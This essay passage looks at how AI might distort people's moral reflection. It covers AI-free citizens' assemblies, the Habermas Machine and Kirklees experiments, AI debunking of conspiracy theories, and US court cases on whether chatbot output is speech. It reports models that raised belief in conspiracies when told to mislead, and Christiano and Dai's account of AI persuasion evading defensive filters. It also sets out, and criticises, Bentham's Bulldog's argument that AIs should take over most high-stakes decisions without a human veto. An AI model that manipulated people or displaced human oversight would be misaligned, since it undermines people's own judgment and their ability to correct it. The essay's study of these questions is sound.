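The papal conclave of May 2025 shut out the most outside communication. The Catholic Register's *Vatican security for conclave sets a gold standard for organizations* describes plans to switch off mobile signals in the Vatican, put military-grade jammers around the Sistine Chapel, and have the cardinals surrender their devices. But according to Ara's *Digits and Andromynas*, the Vatican's spokesman said that nobody would confiscate phones or search the cardinals, and that their promise was enough. Reuters' *Cardinal found with phone during secret conclave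 to elect Pope Leo* (2026) recounts, from a new book, that security officials detected an active phone in the chapel just before the first vote, and that one of the older cardinals found it in his pocket and handed it over. The book gives no sign that he had a motive. It also reveals how the cardinals voted, less than a year after the conclave.

The known breach was apparently an accident, and the equipment caught it. But a good deal of persuasion had taken place before the conclave began. Catholic Culture's *Does this explain the election of Pope Leo?* finds plausible an Italian journalist's account of how earlier meetings built support for the future pope. All four institutions briefly keep out things that officials can recognise, such as phones or bribes, but none can remove the ideas people bring with them.

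### Fifty people and a question about pigs

Suppose a county has to decide whether its schools should keep serving pork from intensive farms. It could ask a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group that hears evidence, discusses it and makes recommendations. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,000 such assemblies and similar forums worldwide. The county could run its assembly without AI.

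The county writes to 10,000 random addresses and draws 50 people from those who volunteer, matching the population in age, sex, education, income and diet. Fifty is a normal size for an assembly, and the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports on one with 40 members. The members should also match the population in how much they use chatbots, because an AI-free assembly will probably attract people who dislike chatbots.

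A pig farmer, a vet and an animal welfare campaigner write a printed briefing of about thirty pages without AI, and each may add objections to what the others wrote. They prefer background sources from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and they name the person who collected any newer figures.

Witnesses speak without slides and spend twice as long answering questions as presenting, because a witness can memorise an AI's best argument but must answer unexpected questions unaided. The members also visit a farm. They leave phones, watches, earbuds and smart glasses in lockers, and staff answer a telephone for urgent calls. Hearing aids and human interpreters are allowed in the room.

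The assembly meets for two blocks of three days, three weeks apart. A single week in a hotel would be easier to keep free of AI, but people with small children or insecure jobs couldn't come. Reflecting on values also takes time, and someone may need to cook without meat for a while before she knows what she thinks. So members go home between the blocks, after promising not to discuss the subject with a chatbot. They keep a paper diary of what changed their minds, and they begin the second block by telling the others about any lapses. Nobody punishes a lapse, since that would teach people to hide it. Members vote by secret ballot at the start, after the first block and at the end.

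### What the lockers can't keep out

Some assembly members will have discussed farming with a chatbot long before they were invited. Chwalisz and colleagues warn that people who have explored a topic this way may arrive with answers rather than questions. Witnesses will also use AI to prepare, and organisers may too. DemocracyNext, which helps design assemblies, lists Claude in its *AI policy* as a research and writing tool, but doesn't let AI produce first drafts of research. A University of Bath blog post describes using ChatGPT to write helpful briefings for an assembly on assisted dying.

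An AI-free assembly stops an AI from adapting its arguments to members' replies during the discussion, or from picking the draft most likely to persuade them, but it can't undo the influence AI has already had on their judgment. Members also have to defend their views to people who have heard different ones. If their chatbots gave them unrelated bad ideas, discussion will probably expose some of them. But if every leading model treats pigs as less important than dogs, all fifty members may arrive with that bias, and nobody will challenge it. This is a serious weakness, because shared bias was the main reason for leaving AI out, and it will get worse as more people grow up with AI. The organisers could at least ask members on arrival how much they use chatbots, and check whether heavy and light users vote differently.

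Few bodies seem to have adopted rules like these to protect people's values. The 2025 conclave was in effect AI-free because the Vatican wanted to prevent eavesdropping and leaks. Some universities have returned to handwritten exams to stop cheating. A German assembly, described in Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, wanted humans to keep responsibility for decisions that affect citizens' rights or benefits, which would restrict officials but would not keep AI out of deliberation. The clearest case of a citizens' group deliberating without AI is the control group in an experiment in northern England.

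### Two groups in Kirklees

*AI-Assisted Mini Publics on Local Climate Action* (Spaiser, Onyonka and Hornsby, 2026) describes two three-hour meetings in April 2026 at a community centre in Kirklees, Yorkshire. The 29 participants were mostly women of Pakistani background, a group seldom heard in climate debates. Both meetings followed the same timetable, with a human facilitator at each table. In the second, participants could also question an AI assistant that drew on selected scientific and local documents. The facilitators typed the questions and read out the answers.

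The group without AI produced 24 proposals and the group with AI produced 18, because using the assistant slowed the discussion. Two council climate officers and a university researcher scored the proposals from 0 to 10 without knowing which group had written them.

| Scorer | Average quality without AI | Average quality with AI |
|---|---|---|
| First council officer | 5.1 | 6.7 |
| Second council officer | 4.9 | 6.6 |
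| Researcher | 3.8 | 5.4 |

The AI group's proposals scored about 37 percent higher on average, which is a large gap. But both groups produced proposals that scored 7, 8 or 9, and the AI group mostly avoided very weak ones. An assembly that excludes AI would therefore lose less than the averages suggest if it discarded its weak ideas before reporting. There was also only one group of each kind, so lively participants or a good facilitator could account for part of the gap.

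The proposals concerned matters such as bike lanes and solar panels, where it helps to know what a council can do, so they offer little evidence of how AI would affect a discussion of what people owe to animals. Participants in both groups were about equally satisfied and, on average, felt better informed about the climate afterwards, but some in the AI group rated their own knowledge lower than before. Spaiser and colleagues suggest that the assistant may lead people to undervalue their own experience. In one exchange, the assistant called the participants' neighbourhood a suburb and then a rural area, and none of them objected in the published excerpt.

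### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known attempt to put AI inside deliberation, a test of a system from Google DeepMind. The system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would come to agree. In groups of about five, people each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system used those predictions to run a simulated election. Members then ranked the leading drafts themselves and criticised the winner, and the system produced revised versions for another vote.

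The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In 75 of the groups, one person was trained as a mediator and also wrote statements, with a bonus promised for successful ones. Members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time. The human mediators weren't professionals. Their statements were also somewhat shorter, but members still preferred the machine's after the researchers adjusted for length.

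Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue, so an 80–20 split scores 60 and an even split scores 0. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 percent. Agreement didn't change when people only read one another's opinions. It did seem to rise similarly when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's. Good mediation, by a human or an AI, may therefore be what brings people together, and an AI-free assembly could hire a good human mediator.

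A virtual assembly of 200 people representative of the UK used the Habermas Machine, and the share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. Views on Brexit didn't change. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that groups had moved because the machine's statements favored one side. That is reassuring, but a statement midway between two positions can still make one side sound more reasonable. The machine chooses among drafts much as Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model did, and views on asylum changed while people were using it even though it was trained to win endorsement rather than change minds.

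*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, because Habermas never said that discussion should be steered towards agreement. Chwalisz and colleagues doubt that the process counts as deliberation, since members never meet. They point to Ireland's assembly on abortion, where testimony from people affected by the law was among the most consequential moments. Tessler and colleagues reply that members may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, but they accept that people lose something by not meeting in person.

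### Time, language and rivals

Human deliberation can be very slow. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how American patients, doctors and advocates worked out fairer rules for allocating donated kidneys. The result was widely praised but took 20 years, longer than people on the waiting list could wait. Human deliberation is also small in scale. Weinberg (2026) argues that AI makes structured dialogue possible among tens of thousands of people instead of dozens. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and replying take more attention than most people can spare. For value reflection this defeats the purpose, because the people represented don't think through the questions themselves.

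Excluding AI also disadvantages some people more than others. A 40-person assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, deliberated in seven languages. An AI tool gave each member a summary of the day in their own language, after human facilitators had checked it. Without AI, the organisers would have to find translators for all seven languages or leave people out. Long printed briefings favour members with more education, and someone who struggles to put a feeling into words may have less influence than a more fluent member. Human helpers can make up for much of this, but a poor council might avoid paying for them by inviting only people who need no help.

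Keeping AI out of deliberation loses more expertise as AI improves. The Kirklees assistant used a 2024 model and the Habermas Machine a 2022 model, so leaving out today's systems would probably lose more expertise than those experiments suggest. William MacAskill thinks people are more likely to rely on AI too little than too much.

Rivals that use AI will also have an advantage over an assembly that doesn't. An hour after the assembly publishes its report on school pork, a meat producers' association could use AI to send every councillor a different rebuttal. Once the members have finished deliberating, the county could let its staff use AI to answer these rebuttals. This would protect the members' reasoning from the exchange of AI-written arguments, but it wouldn't protect the councillors, who have the final vote.

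### Letting AI in part of the way

Most of these costs come from excluding AI completely, and an assembly could exclude it from only some of the work.

| Design | What AI does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full exclusion | Nothing | Slow, and harder for some to join |
| Access only | Translates, captions and transcribes | Its wording can favour one side |
| Facts only | Answers factual questions | Its choice of facts can change values |
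| Questions only | Asks members to explain their views | The order of questions can steer them |
| Human-only first and last rounds | Helps in the middle | Its influence carries over |

Chwalisz and colleagues would judge each use of AI by whether people can still do the work themselves without it. They consider translation and transcription almost harmless by this test. An AI-written first summary does some harm but may be worthwhile if members revise it. Having AI work out what the group thinks defeats the purpose of meeting, and facilitators report that groups lose energy when this happens.

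An AI used only to provide facts can still persuade people. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling models to concentrate on facts made them more persuasive. An assistant could tell the members nothing false and still sway them by mentioning crowded pens in every answer. The organisers could limit the assistant to documents that both the farmer and the campaigner have approved, and publish its answers.

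AI that only asks questions works more like a good facilitator. In Japan, assembly members have used an app called Cartographer after hearing an expert. Each member first uses it alone to work out what they think and what they don't yet understand, and then everyone at the table looks at the results together. Its developer, Shutaro Aoyama, calls the worst outcome "ventriloquism with good UX" and admits that the order of questions and the wording of summaries can shape what people think.

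When the first and last rounds are human-only, members write down their views and reasons before any AI is available, use it in the middle, and then put it away to discuss and vote. The AI can still influence the last round, because a short chat can affect moral judgments for weeks. But the ballots would show when opinions changed, and members could ask one another what had changed their minds.

A county with more money could run two assemblies on the same question, one with AI and one without, as in Kirklees. With 50 members in each, a gap of ten percentage points between their final votes could easily be chance, so showing a pattern would take several pairs, perhaps in different counties. Even a consistent gap wouldn't show which side was right, so the members of both assemblies could spend a day together, without AI, comparing the arguments that had persuaded them.

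## The case for protecting reflection with better AI

An assembly without AI leaves human reasoning about values as it is, and some people think that reasoning is too poor to leave alone. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues that nearly every past society routinely did terrible things, such as torturing prisoners or oppressing people for their race or religion, and that it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid serious moral error. Most people have never thought about whether the suffering of wild animals matters. The woman who visited a pig farm had eaten meat all her life before she asked whether she should.

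Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), thinks AI could help a lot with this. It could show people what a moral principle would mean in practice, predict which ways of deliberating will go wrong, and explain which factual beliefs lie behind a moral disagreement. The woman might learn that she and her brother disagree mostly because he thinks pigs barely feel pain.

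In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), William MacAskill guesses that society is more likely to rely on AI advice too little than too much. People may distrust AI, institutions change slowly, and rules on procurement and data privacy may keep governments from using the best AI advisors. If AI progress becomes very fast, leaders may also have to make the most important decisions before they are used to the new tools.

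These reasons apply more to a ministry than to the woman at home, who can ask a chatbot about pigs without anyone's approval. The Claude users who asked the AI's permission for basic decisions were clearly relying on it too much. Governments could easily use AI advice too little while many of their citizens use it too much.

MacAskill accepts that strong persuasion could give power to whoever has it first, and that AI could produce impressive arguments for so many false claims that people wouldn't know which AI to trust. But an AI can check ten thousand tailored messages for tricks, which no person could do. Supporters therefore want everyone to have a capable AI working for them, which assumes that the law or the market can make such an advisor loyal. MacAskill also hopes for advisors of good character that push back, "gently guiding the user to have more enlightened aims". Someone who wants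 prior consent would say that this kind of influence needs permission.

### Four tools

The simplest tool is an assistant that reads what the woman reads and warns her when it is misleading. An advertisement might say that families own 95 percent of a company's farms, above a photograph of a pig on grass. The assistant finds that the claim is true, but estimates that most readers will conclude the pigs live outdoors. It compares this conclusion with what it can find out about the farms, and adds a note if the pigs live in sheds. An ordinary fact-checker would have passed the advertisement, because it contains no false sentence. But the assistant needs a fact to compare the reader's conclusion with, so it couldn't check an advertisement that says good parents give their children meat.

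Two AIs could also argue opposite sides while she judges. Each gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so if one cites a false statistic that she would miss, the other has a reason to point it out. She doesn't have to follow the whole argument. If they disagree about whether sheds make pigs miserable, they can break the dispute into smaller claims until they reach one she can check, such as whether a particular study found less tail-biting among pigs with straw. Finnveden expects spot checks like this to let people distrust unsupported AI statements while still believing well-supported ones. He wants experiments on which kinds of argument lead people to the truth. However, two copies of the same model may share a blind spot about pigs that neither will mention. And once they agree on the facts, they may still disagree about how much a pig's misery matters, which she can't check in a study.

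A user can't run experiments on her own AI advisor, but an independent agency could run them for everyone. MacAskill suggests an agency that rates models on how much they improve their users' beliefs and decisions. Finnveden lists several things evaluators could publish.

| What evaluators examine | What would count against an AI |
|---|---|
| A sample of its statements | Many are clearly false |
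| Its answers to different audiences | It tells farmers and vegetarians opposite things |
| Similar questions, only some of which affect the developer's interests | It is more evasive about those, or uses different sources |
| People's factual knowledge after talking with it | They know less than people who didn't |

The last test is the most useful, because an AI can mislead people without writing a false sentence. Suppose 1,000 people answer twenty questions about farming, and half of them talk with the advisor about related matters first. If that half averages 12 correct answers and the other half 14, the advisor is probably misleading people. An advisor that passes this test could still interfere with people's values, so the agency could also ask users to give the best case against their new opinion. Someone whom the advisor had merely flattered would probably find that hard.

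*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes "value-stewardship agents" that would help people work out what they care about, then act on those values without eroding them. One way to do this is to record what a person pays attention to when making a choice that matters to them, and to let the person read and dispute the record. If a user says she wants to live healthily, the agent asks whether she means enjoying physical activity or getting better blood tests.

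The woman's record in January might say that when she plans dinner, she considers whether an animal suffered and whether the meal will bring her family together. If the record lists only convenience by June, she can ask what happened. Edelman and colleagues also describe ways to judge whether a change is an improvement by the person's own standards. A new value might correct an omission in the old one, as when someone who cared about dogs comes to care about any animal that can suffer. Or it might explain when each of two conflicting values should come first. Respect for the other person, for example, can explain when to put honesty before tact and when to do the reverse. A change from kindness to convenience neither corrects an omission nor resolves a conflict in this way.

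An earlier project they describe shows both the promise and the difficulty. A language model interviewed Americans about how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some began with answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". After reflecting, they talked about whether she could consult trusted mentors, or connect the choice to her own faith and conscience. The participants then judged which values were wiser in which situations, and 89 percent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest.

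A devout participant might say that the Bible's teaching was itself the value, and that the interviewer treated it as a slogan to get past. Edelman and colleagues consider it an open question how to tell real moral help from subtle manipulation, and they call models of this kind "still mostly theoretical".

### Is it easier to persuade people of the truth?

These tools would work much better if AI were better at conveying true claims than false ones. Finnveden calls this asymmetric persuasion, and would measure it by comparing how well an AI can persuade people of true things with how well it can persuade them of anything. If there is no difference, a more persuasive model helps liars as much as it helps honest people. Developers could easily neglect the difference because, as Barnes pointed out, it is easier to train an AI to persuade than to explain correctly. In 2024 Finnveden cited one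 test in which models seemed significantly better at arguing for the truth.

A well-known experiment from the same year looked even more encouraging. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to correct conspiracy theories had failed because the evidence was too weak and too general. They asked people about a conspiracy theory they believed in and had them rate their belief from 0 to 100. Each person then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded with evidence tailored to their theory. Afterward, they rated their belief again. A control group talked with the AI about an unrelated topic.

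Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, for example from 80 to 64. In the first of the two experiments, the researchers asked again after ten days and two months, and the effect was still there at two months. Even people with deeply entrenched beliefs changed their minds somewhat, and belief in theories that the conversation hadn't covered also fell. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, considers the method a very important advance because researchers previously had to rely mostly on fixed materials that couldn't respond to people.

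The paper later needed correcting. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers told *Science* that they had not screened participants quite as described, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data covering 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The average effect is still about 20 percent and still lasts two months.

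Later experiments found similar results, though most come from the same group. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, and the effect persisted in most of them. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) reduced Republicans' belief in election fraud, most of all among the firmest believers. Tailoring the arguments to people's values worked no better than tailoring them to the facts of each claim. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that the method works even when people think they are talking with a human. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, a separate Dutch and German team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), concluded that chatbots succeed despite, not because of, people seeing them as AI.

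But all this shows only that AI can argue well for the truth. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that leading models told to mislead people could increase their belief in conspiracy theories. Some models were at least as good at this as at reducing belief. One model mostly refused and gave accurate information instead, so a developer can give truth some advantage over falsehood by training a model to refuse such requests.

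The study also found advantages for the truth that didn't depend on refusals. Very large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued against a conspiracy theory than when it argued for one, and arguments against also had more effect on what people were willing to share. When people talked with a misleading AI and then immediately saw a correction of its false claims, they typically ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. This is good evidence for having an AI on one's side that can answer at once, since a correction weeks later might do less. It also suggests that honest AI might win when it competes with misleading AI for the same audience.

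But conspiracy theories are a fairly easy test because they rest on claims that someone can check. An AI could persuade the woman that pigs' pain matters less than her family's traditions without making a false claim that anyone could correct.

### Christiano and Dai on filters

In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, discussed with Wei Dai whether AI could protect people from a highly capable persuader. Christiano expected people to ignore most messages from strangers. Automated systems would check the rest first and tell the reader what effect each message was meant to have. Some senders would have to pay a deposit or accept legal liability, so that they could be penalized for manipulation even if the victim noticed it only later.

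Christiano mainly argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as producing one. An attacker's AI might draft a hundred messages and send the one it predicts will work best. A defender's AI of equal ability can make the same prediction and warn the reader. He compared this to computer security, and thought civilisation might fail to cope even though the problem didn't seem especially hard in principle.

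Dai asked what would happen if someone told an AI to talk with Christiano, possibly for years, until he adopted some ideology and began spreading it. Each message could look like part of a normal conversation about morality. Dai could imagine a filter that learns what the uncompromised Dai would say and flags anything unusual. But if Dai changed his mind for good reasons, his own AI would have to warn him that Christiano's AI might block him if he said so. Moral progress would then depend on what the filters let through. If the filters were bad, people might be unable to improve them together, because anyone who proposed a change could be trying to manipulate the others.

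Christiano replied that a filter should judge the effects of a message rather than guess whether its sender was compromised. In his simplest model, X is the judgment he would reach after ideal reflection, X′ is the judgment he actually reaches, and X″ is his AI's best guess about X, which the AI acts on. Suppose the AI knows that a message raises his support for a policy by 10 points, whether or not the policy is good. If he reads it and reports 70, the AI acts as if he had reported 60. As long as the AI knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker can't push X″ in any direction the attacker can predict.

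This protects what the AI does on Christiano's behalf, but Christiano himself still supports the policy at 70, which means much of the harm to value reflection has already happened.

He also acknowledged that nobody has a definition of ideal reflection. An attacker could think of several things a person might naturally say and send only the one that best supports the ideology. The defender's AI could tell that this message favours the ideology, but might not be able to tell whether the sender picked it for that reason or whether good reasoning leads there. Christiano thought the AI would identify the pattern as suspicious after a few such messages. But an honest person with several good arguments for the same conclusion would produce much the same pattern.

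Dai was most worried about false philosophical claims that neither the person nor the AI could recognise as false. To catch them, an AI would need to tell which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true conclusions in philosophy, and nobody knows how to train an AI to do that. In a separate exchange, another researcher suggested that the AI could just point out that an argument was one-sided and offer counterarguments. Dai answered that people can fall for bad counterarguments too. Friends might also stop sending each other arguments, for fear that the recipient's AI would persuade them of the opposite.

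That researcher put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI persuasion at about one in a thousand, roughly a hundredth of the chance from misaligned AI. The researcher reasoned partly that a catastrophe would require attackers to be better at persuading than defenders were at resisting, or people to choose not to defend themselves. Dai thought the risk from misalignment was only one to five times as large as the risk from persuasion. Both were guessing, but the gap between their estimates shows how much depends on whether defence works.

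Christiano hoped people could put off most moral deliberation until the period of very fast technological change was over. The woman can't put off her question entirely, because she has to eat in the meantime. Christiano was less sure that people would wait, since they might go on arguing online and tell their AIs not to interfere. Dai still had doubts in 2026, when a Forethought interview covered whether AI's competence in philosophy will fall dangerously far behind its ability in coding, mathematics and science.

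### Leaving moral decisions to AI

Bentham's Bulldog thinks that better advice won't be enough, because people ignore moral advice they don't like. Many who conclude that eating meat is wrong keep eating it, and they would probably also ignore an AI that told them to make large sacrifices for wild animals. He would therefore let AIs make most high-stakes decisions, since they could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and fast enough to deal with very rapid change. He opposes giving humans a veto, which he compares to letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen at chess.

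He doesn't want to do this yet. The AIs would first have to show that they have no hidden aims, that they are excellent at philosophy, and that their preferences are stable but change for good reasons. Before taking over most decisions, they would have to be vastly more intelligent than people and have done well on smaller ones, such as running a company. They also shouldn't want to lock in their current values. The change could come gradually, for example through political rights for conscious AIs.

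The obvious objection to letting AIs decide is that it defeats the purpose of safeguards such as rights, consent and AI-free assemblies, which exist so that people can work out their own values and act on them. People may get better outcomes without having thought about anything. Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already leave most decisions to representatives, and that democratic participation is plausibly valuable only for its results. He also expects most future minds to be digital, and thinks excluding them from power would be a far larger injustice than reducing human power. As a compromise, humans could keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe.

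The comparison with representatives is weaker than it looks, since voters can judge a politician and vote for someone else. The compromise is a better answer because it would leave people in charge of their own lives and communities. But whether the compromise is enough depends on why reflection matters. If reflection matters only because it leads to good decisions, a much better decision-maker should replace it. If part of its value is that people come to hold their values through their own thinking, even a perfect AI couldn't reflect for them.

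The chess comparison also has a practical problem, because anyone can see that Carlsen wins his games, but there is no such test for moral decisions. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs are better than the best humans, and building benchmarks for philosophy. Once people are confident of an AI's ability, they could ask it whether moral truths exist. In a 2026 interview for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse doubted that AIs can judge their own philosophical progress as well as such plans require. The interview also covered whether people could recognise philosophy beyond their own level. This is close to Dai's problem with filters, except that a mistake here could affect every important decision at once. People would also be deciding whether to hand over power after years of talking with AIs about it, so they would need protection from manipulation before they could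 decide safely.

Bentham's Bulldog would ideally make an early handover reversible, through a legal process that lets humans take back control. But people would still need to be able to tell when the AIs had gone wrong, and they might be badly out of practice after leaving the hardest moral questions to AIs for fifty years.

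## The case against restricting AI persuasion

A rule that stops AI from manipulating people will probably also stop some arguments that people would have been better off hearing. Opponents of restriction think this is reason enough to reject most limits on AI persuasion. Some of them also doubt that AI changes many minds in practice, but their principled objection would apply even if it did.

### Unpopular arguments

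Most moral improvements that people now take for granted began as minority opinions whose supporters had to persuade everyone else. People turned against slavery partly because campaigners gave them pamphlets, sermons, diagrams of packed slave ships and, later, novels that made them cry. Much of this worked on people's feelings, and a hostile official could have called it manipulation. In 1835 American abolitionists mailed pamphlets to the South, but postmasters there refused to deliver them, and the Postmaster General allowed the refusals. These officials thought they were protecting the public from dangerous agitation.

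A woman deciding whether to keep eating meat may need a push to consider stopping, because her family recipes, local restaurants and most of the food advertising she sees already encourage her to eat it. An animal charity can't pay people to talk with a million meat-eaters, but it might be able to afford a chatbot that does. Limiting AI persuasion would hurt the charity more than the meat producers, who have other ways to reach her.

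Officials who decide that an argument is too dangerous for another adult have heard it themselves and trust their own judgment of it, so they need some reason to trust that adult's judgment less. And if a family member may make the argument, it isn't obvious why a machine may not.

Opponents worry most about who would define manipulation. People tend to find their own side's emotional appeals moving and the other side's manipulative, and there is no reason to think regulators are different. A vague definition would let them act on that tendency without noticing it.

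### A rule against changing moral beliefs

Suppose a country forbids AI from changing people's moral beliefs. Inspectors ask 1,000 users of each chatbot to rate their agreement with a moral statement from 0 to 100, before and after talking with the chatbot. They ban the chatbot if average agreement rises by more than 5 points. The rule doesn't favour any particular belief.

Suppose also that all the chatbots are equally persuasive, and that each moves its users' average agreement a fifth of the way to 100, or full agreement. If the average starts at b, it rises by 0.2 × (100 − b).

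| What the chatbot argues | Average before | Average after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery is wrong (today) | 98 | 98.4 | Allowed |
| Slavery is wrong (a slaveholding town in 1835) | 20 | 36 | Banned |
| Eating meat is wrong | 15 | 32 | Banned |
| Eating meat is fine | 85 | 88 | Allowed |
| Forcing people to fight is wrong | 50 | 60 | Banned |
| Conscription would make the country safer | 50 | 60 | Not covered |

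These invented numbers illustrate the problem. The rise stays within 5 points whenever b is at least 75, so a chatbot may argue for anything that most people already firmly believe. The rule would allow it to argue against slavery today, when hardly anyone needs persuading, but would have prohibited the same argument when many people did.

The last two rows concern a government that wants to bring back conscription. Its own chatbot makes claims about safety, which are claims about consequences, so the rule doesn't apply. Its critics say that forcing people to fight is wrong, which is a moral belief, so the rule bans their chatbot. An official of the same government would decide which statements count as moral.

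The rule would even allow the advisor that reassured the woman until her doubts faded. If inspectors had asked for her views before she visited the pig farm and again after six months of reassurance, they would have found no change.

A rule against AI arguing for unusual views would ban a chatbot that argues for slavery today, which is a real benefit. But the rule would block unusual views whether or not they are bad, so anyone who suspects that present values contain serious mistakes should expect it to protect those mistakes too.

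### Colorado's law on conversion therapy

Lawmakers could forbid attempts to change people's minds instead of measuring results. Colorado did something like this in 2019, when it barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. The law still let them offer acceptance and support to minors exploring their identity, and help those undergoing gender transition. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor whose only treatment is talking with her clients, sued. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with her.

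American courts presume that a law violates the First Amendment if it restricts speech because of its subject or message. The government must then prove that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, a test called strict scrutiny that few laws pass. Courts are most suspicious of laws that favour one viewpoint on a subject. Colorado's law let a counsellor help a gay teenager accept his orientation but not help him try to change it, so the Supreme Court held that the law discriminated by viewpoint and that the lower courts had reviewed it too leniently.

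Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion gives an example of the status quo problem. The American Psychiatric Association once classed homosexuality as a mental disorder. If a state had banned "substandard care" at the time, counsellors who told gay clients that nothing was wrong with them could have lost their licences.

In dissent, Justice Jackson wrote that states have long regulated medical treatment, including talk therapy, and that the medical profession broadly agrees that conversion therapy is ineffective and harmful. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* warns that the decision weakens states' power to protect children from harmful therapy. This criticism seems stronger for therapy than for moral persuasion, because researchers can study whether a treatment makes teenagers more depressed, but no comparable study could show that becoming a vegetarian is a harm.

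A ban on AI changing moral beliefs might fare better than Colorado's law because it would name no viewpoint. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote that a viewpoint-neutral law about therapy would have raised a harder question. The Court sometimes relaxes its review when there is no realistic possibility that the government is suppressing ideas, but that would be hard to argue for a ban that allows "eating meat is fine" and forbids "eating meat is wrong." Calling persuasion a product feature might not help either, since Colorado called talk therapy "conduct" and the Court refused to treat that label as decisive.

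The U.S. Supreme Court listed several kinds of law that usually don't face strict scrutiny, including laws against fraud and defamation, laws that regulate conduct and affect speech only incidentally, and requirements to disclose factual, uncontroversial information in commercial speech. (The Court also upheld fairness rules for broadcasters in *Red Lion* in 1969, on grounds specific to broadcasting.) So a law that made a supermarket's cooking assistant say who paid for it would probably face an easier test, but a law that made it warn users of its bias about the ethics of meat probably wouldn't, because people would disagree about what counts as bias.

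### Garcia v. Character Technologies

These protections cover a chatbot's answers only if the answers count as speech. The first prominent case on this question began after a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and Character Technologies, the maker of the chatbot app he had been using. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims.

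On 21 May 2025, the U.S. District Court (2025) for the Middle District of Florida held that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. Judge Anne Conway compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to defend the rights of young male customers. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". The company had compared its chatbots to video games without explaining how they were alike. Games have First Amendment protection because they communicate ideas through devices such as characters, dialogue and plot. The company needed to show that its chatbots' output did something similar. The judge let most of Garcia's claims go forward. She left the speech question open, so it is wrong to cite the case as a ruling that AI output isn't speech.

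FIRE, an American free speech group, asked the judge in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) to let a higher court quickly settle whether chatbot output is protected speech, because early rulings on new technology can shape the law for decades. It argued that developers express themselves in how they train a model, and users in what they ask of it. It did not argue that chatbots themselves have rights. If the output had no protection, FIRE warned, the government would have "almost limitless power" to decide what AI may tell people, and private litigants who disliked an idea could force developers to remove it.

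Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* sets out the argument that a language model's output isn't speech, because the model strings words together by probability and intends to communicate nothing. At a September panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), the lawyer Corbin Barthold answered a version of this argument by appealing to the rights of listeners. Aristotle is dead and may have no First Amendment rights, he argued, but people still have a right to read him. The analogy is imperfect, since Aristotle meant what he wrote. But people can weigh a good argument whether or not anyone meant it, and if the right belongs to them, the chatbot's lack of intentions seems to matter much less.

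No later decision has settled the question. The parties in Garcia's case reached a settlement, and in July 2026 the Columbia Journalism Review reported that courts had still given no definitive guidance. Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October, as Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reports. Other courts have dealt with related questions:

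- A Georgia state court suggested that chatbot output could be expressive speech, according to Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?*
- In July 2026 a court refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit over false statements by Google's AI, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports.
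- In August a federal judge in California again declined to block a law that bars social media companies from showing children algorithmic feeds without parental consent. According to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*, the judge said that algorithms predicting what users will find interesting aren't protected speech.
- OpenAI has raised a free speech defence against a widow who says ChatGPT helped plan the shooting that killed her husband, which she disputes in Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

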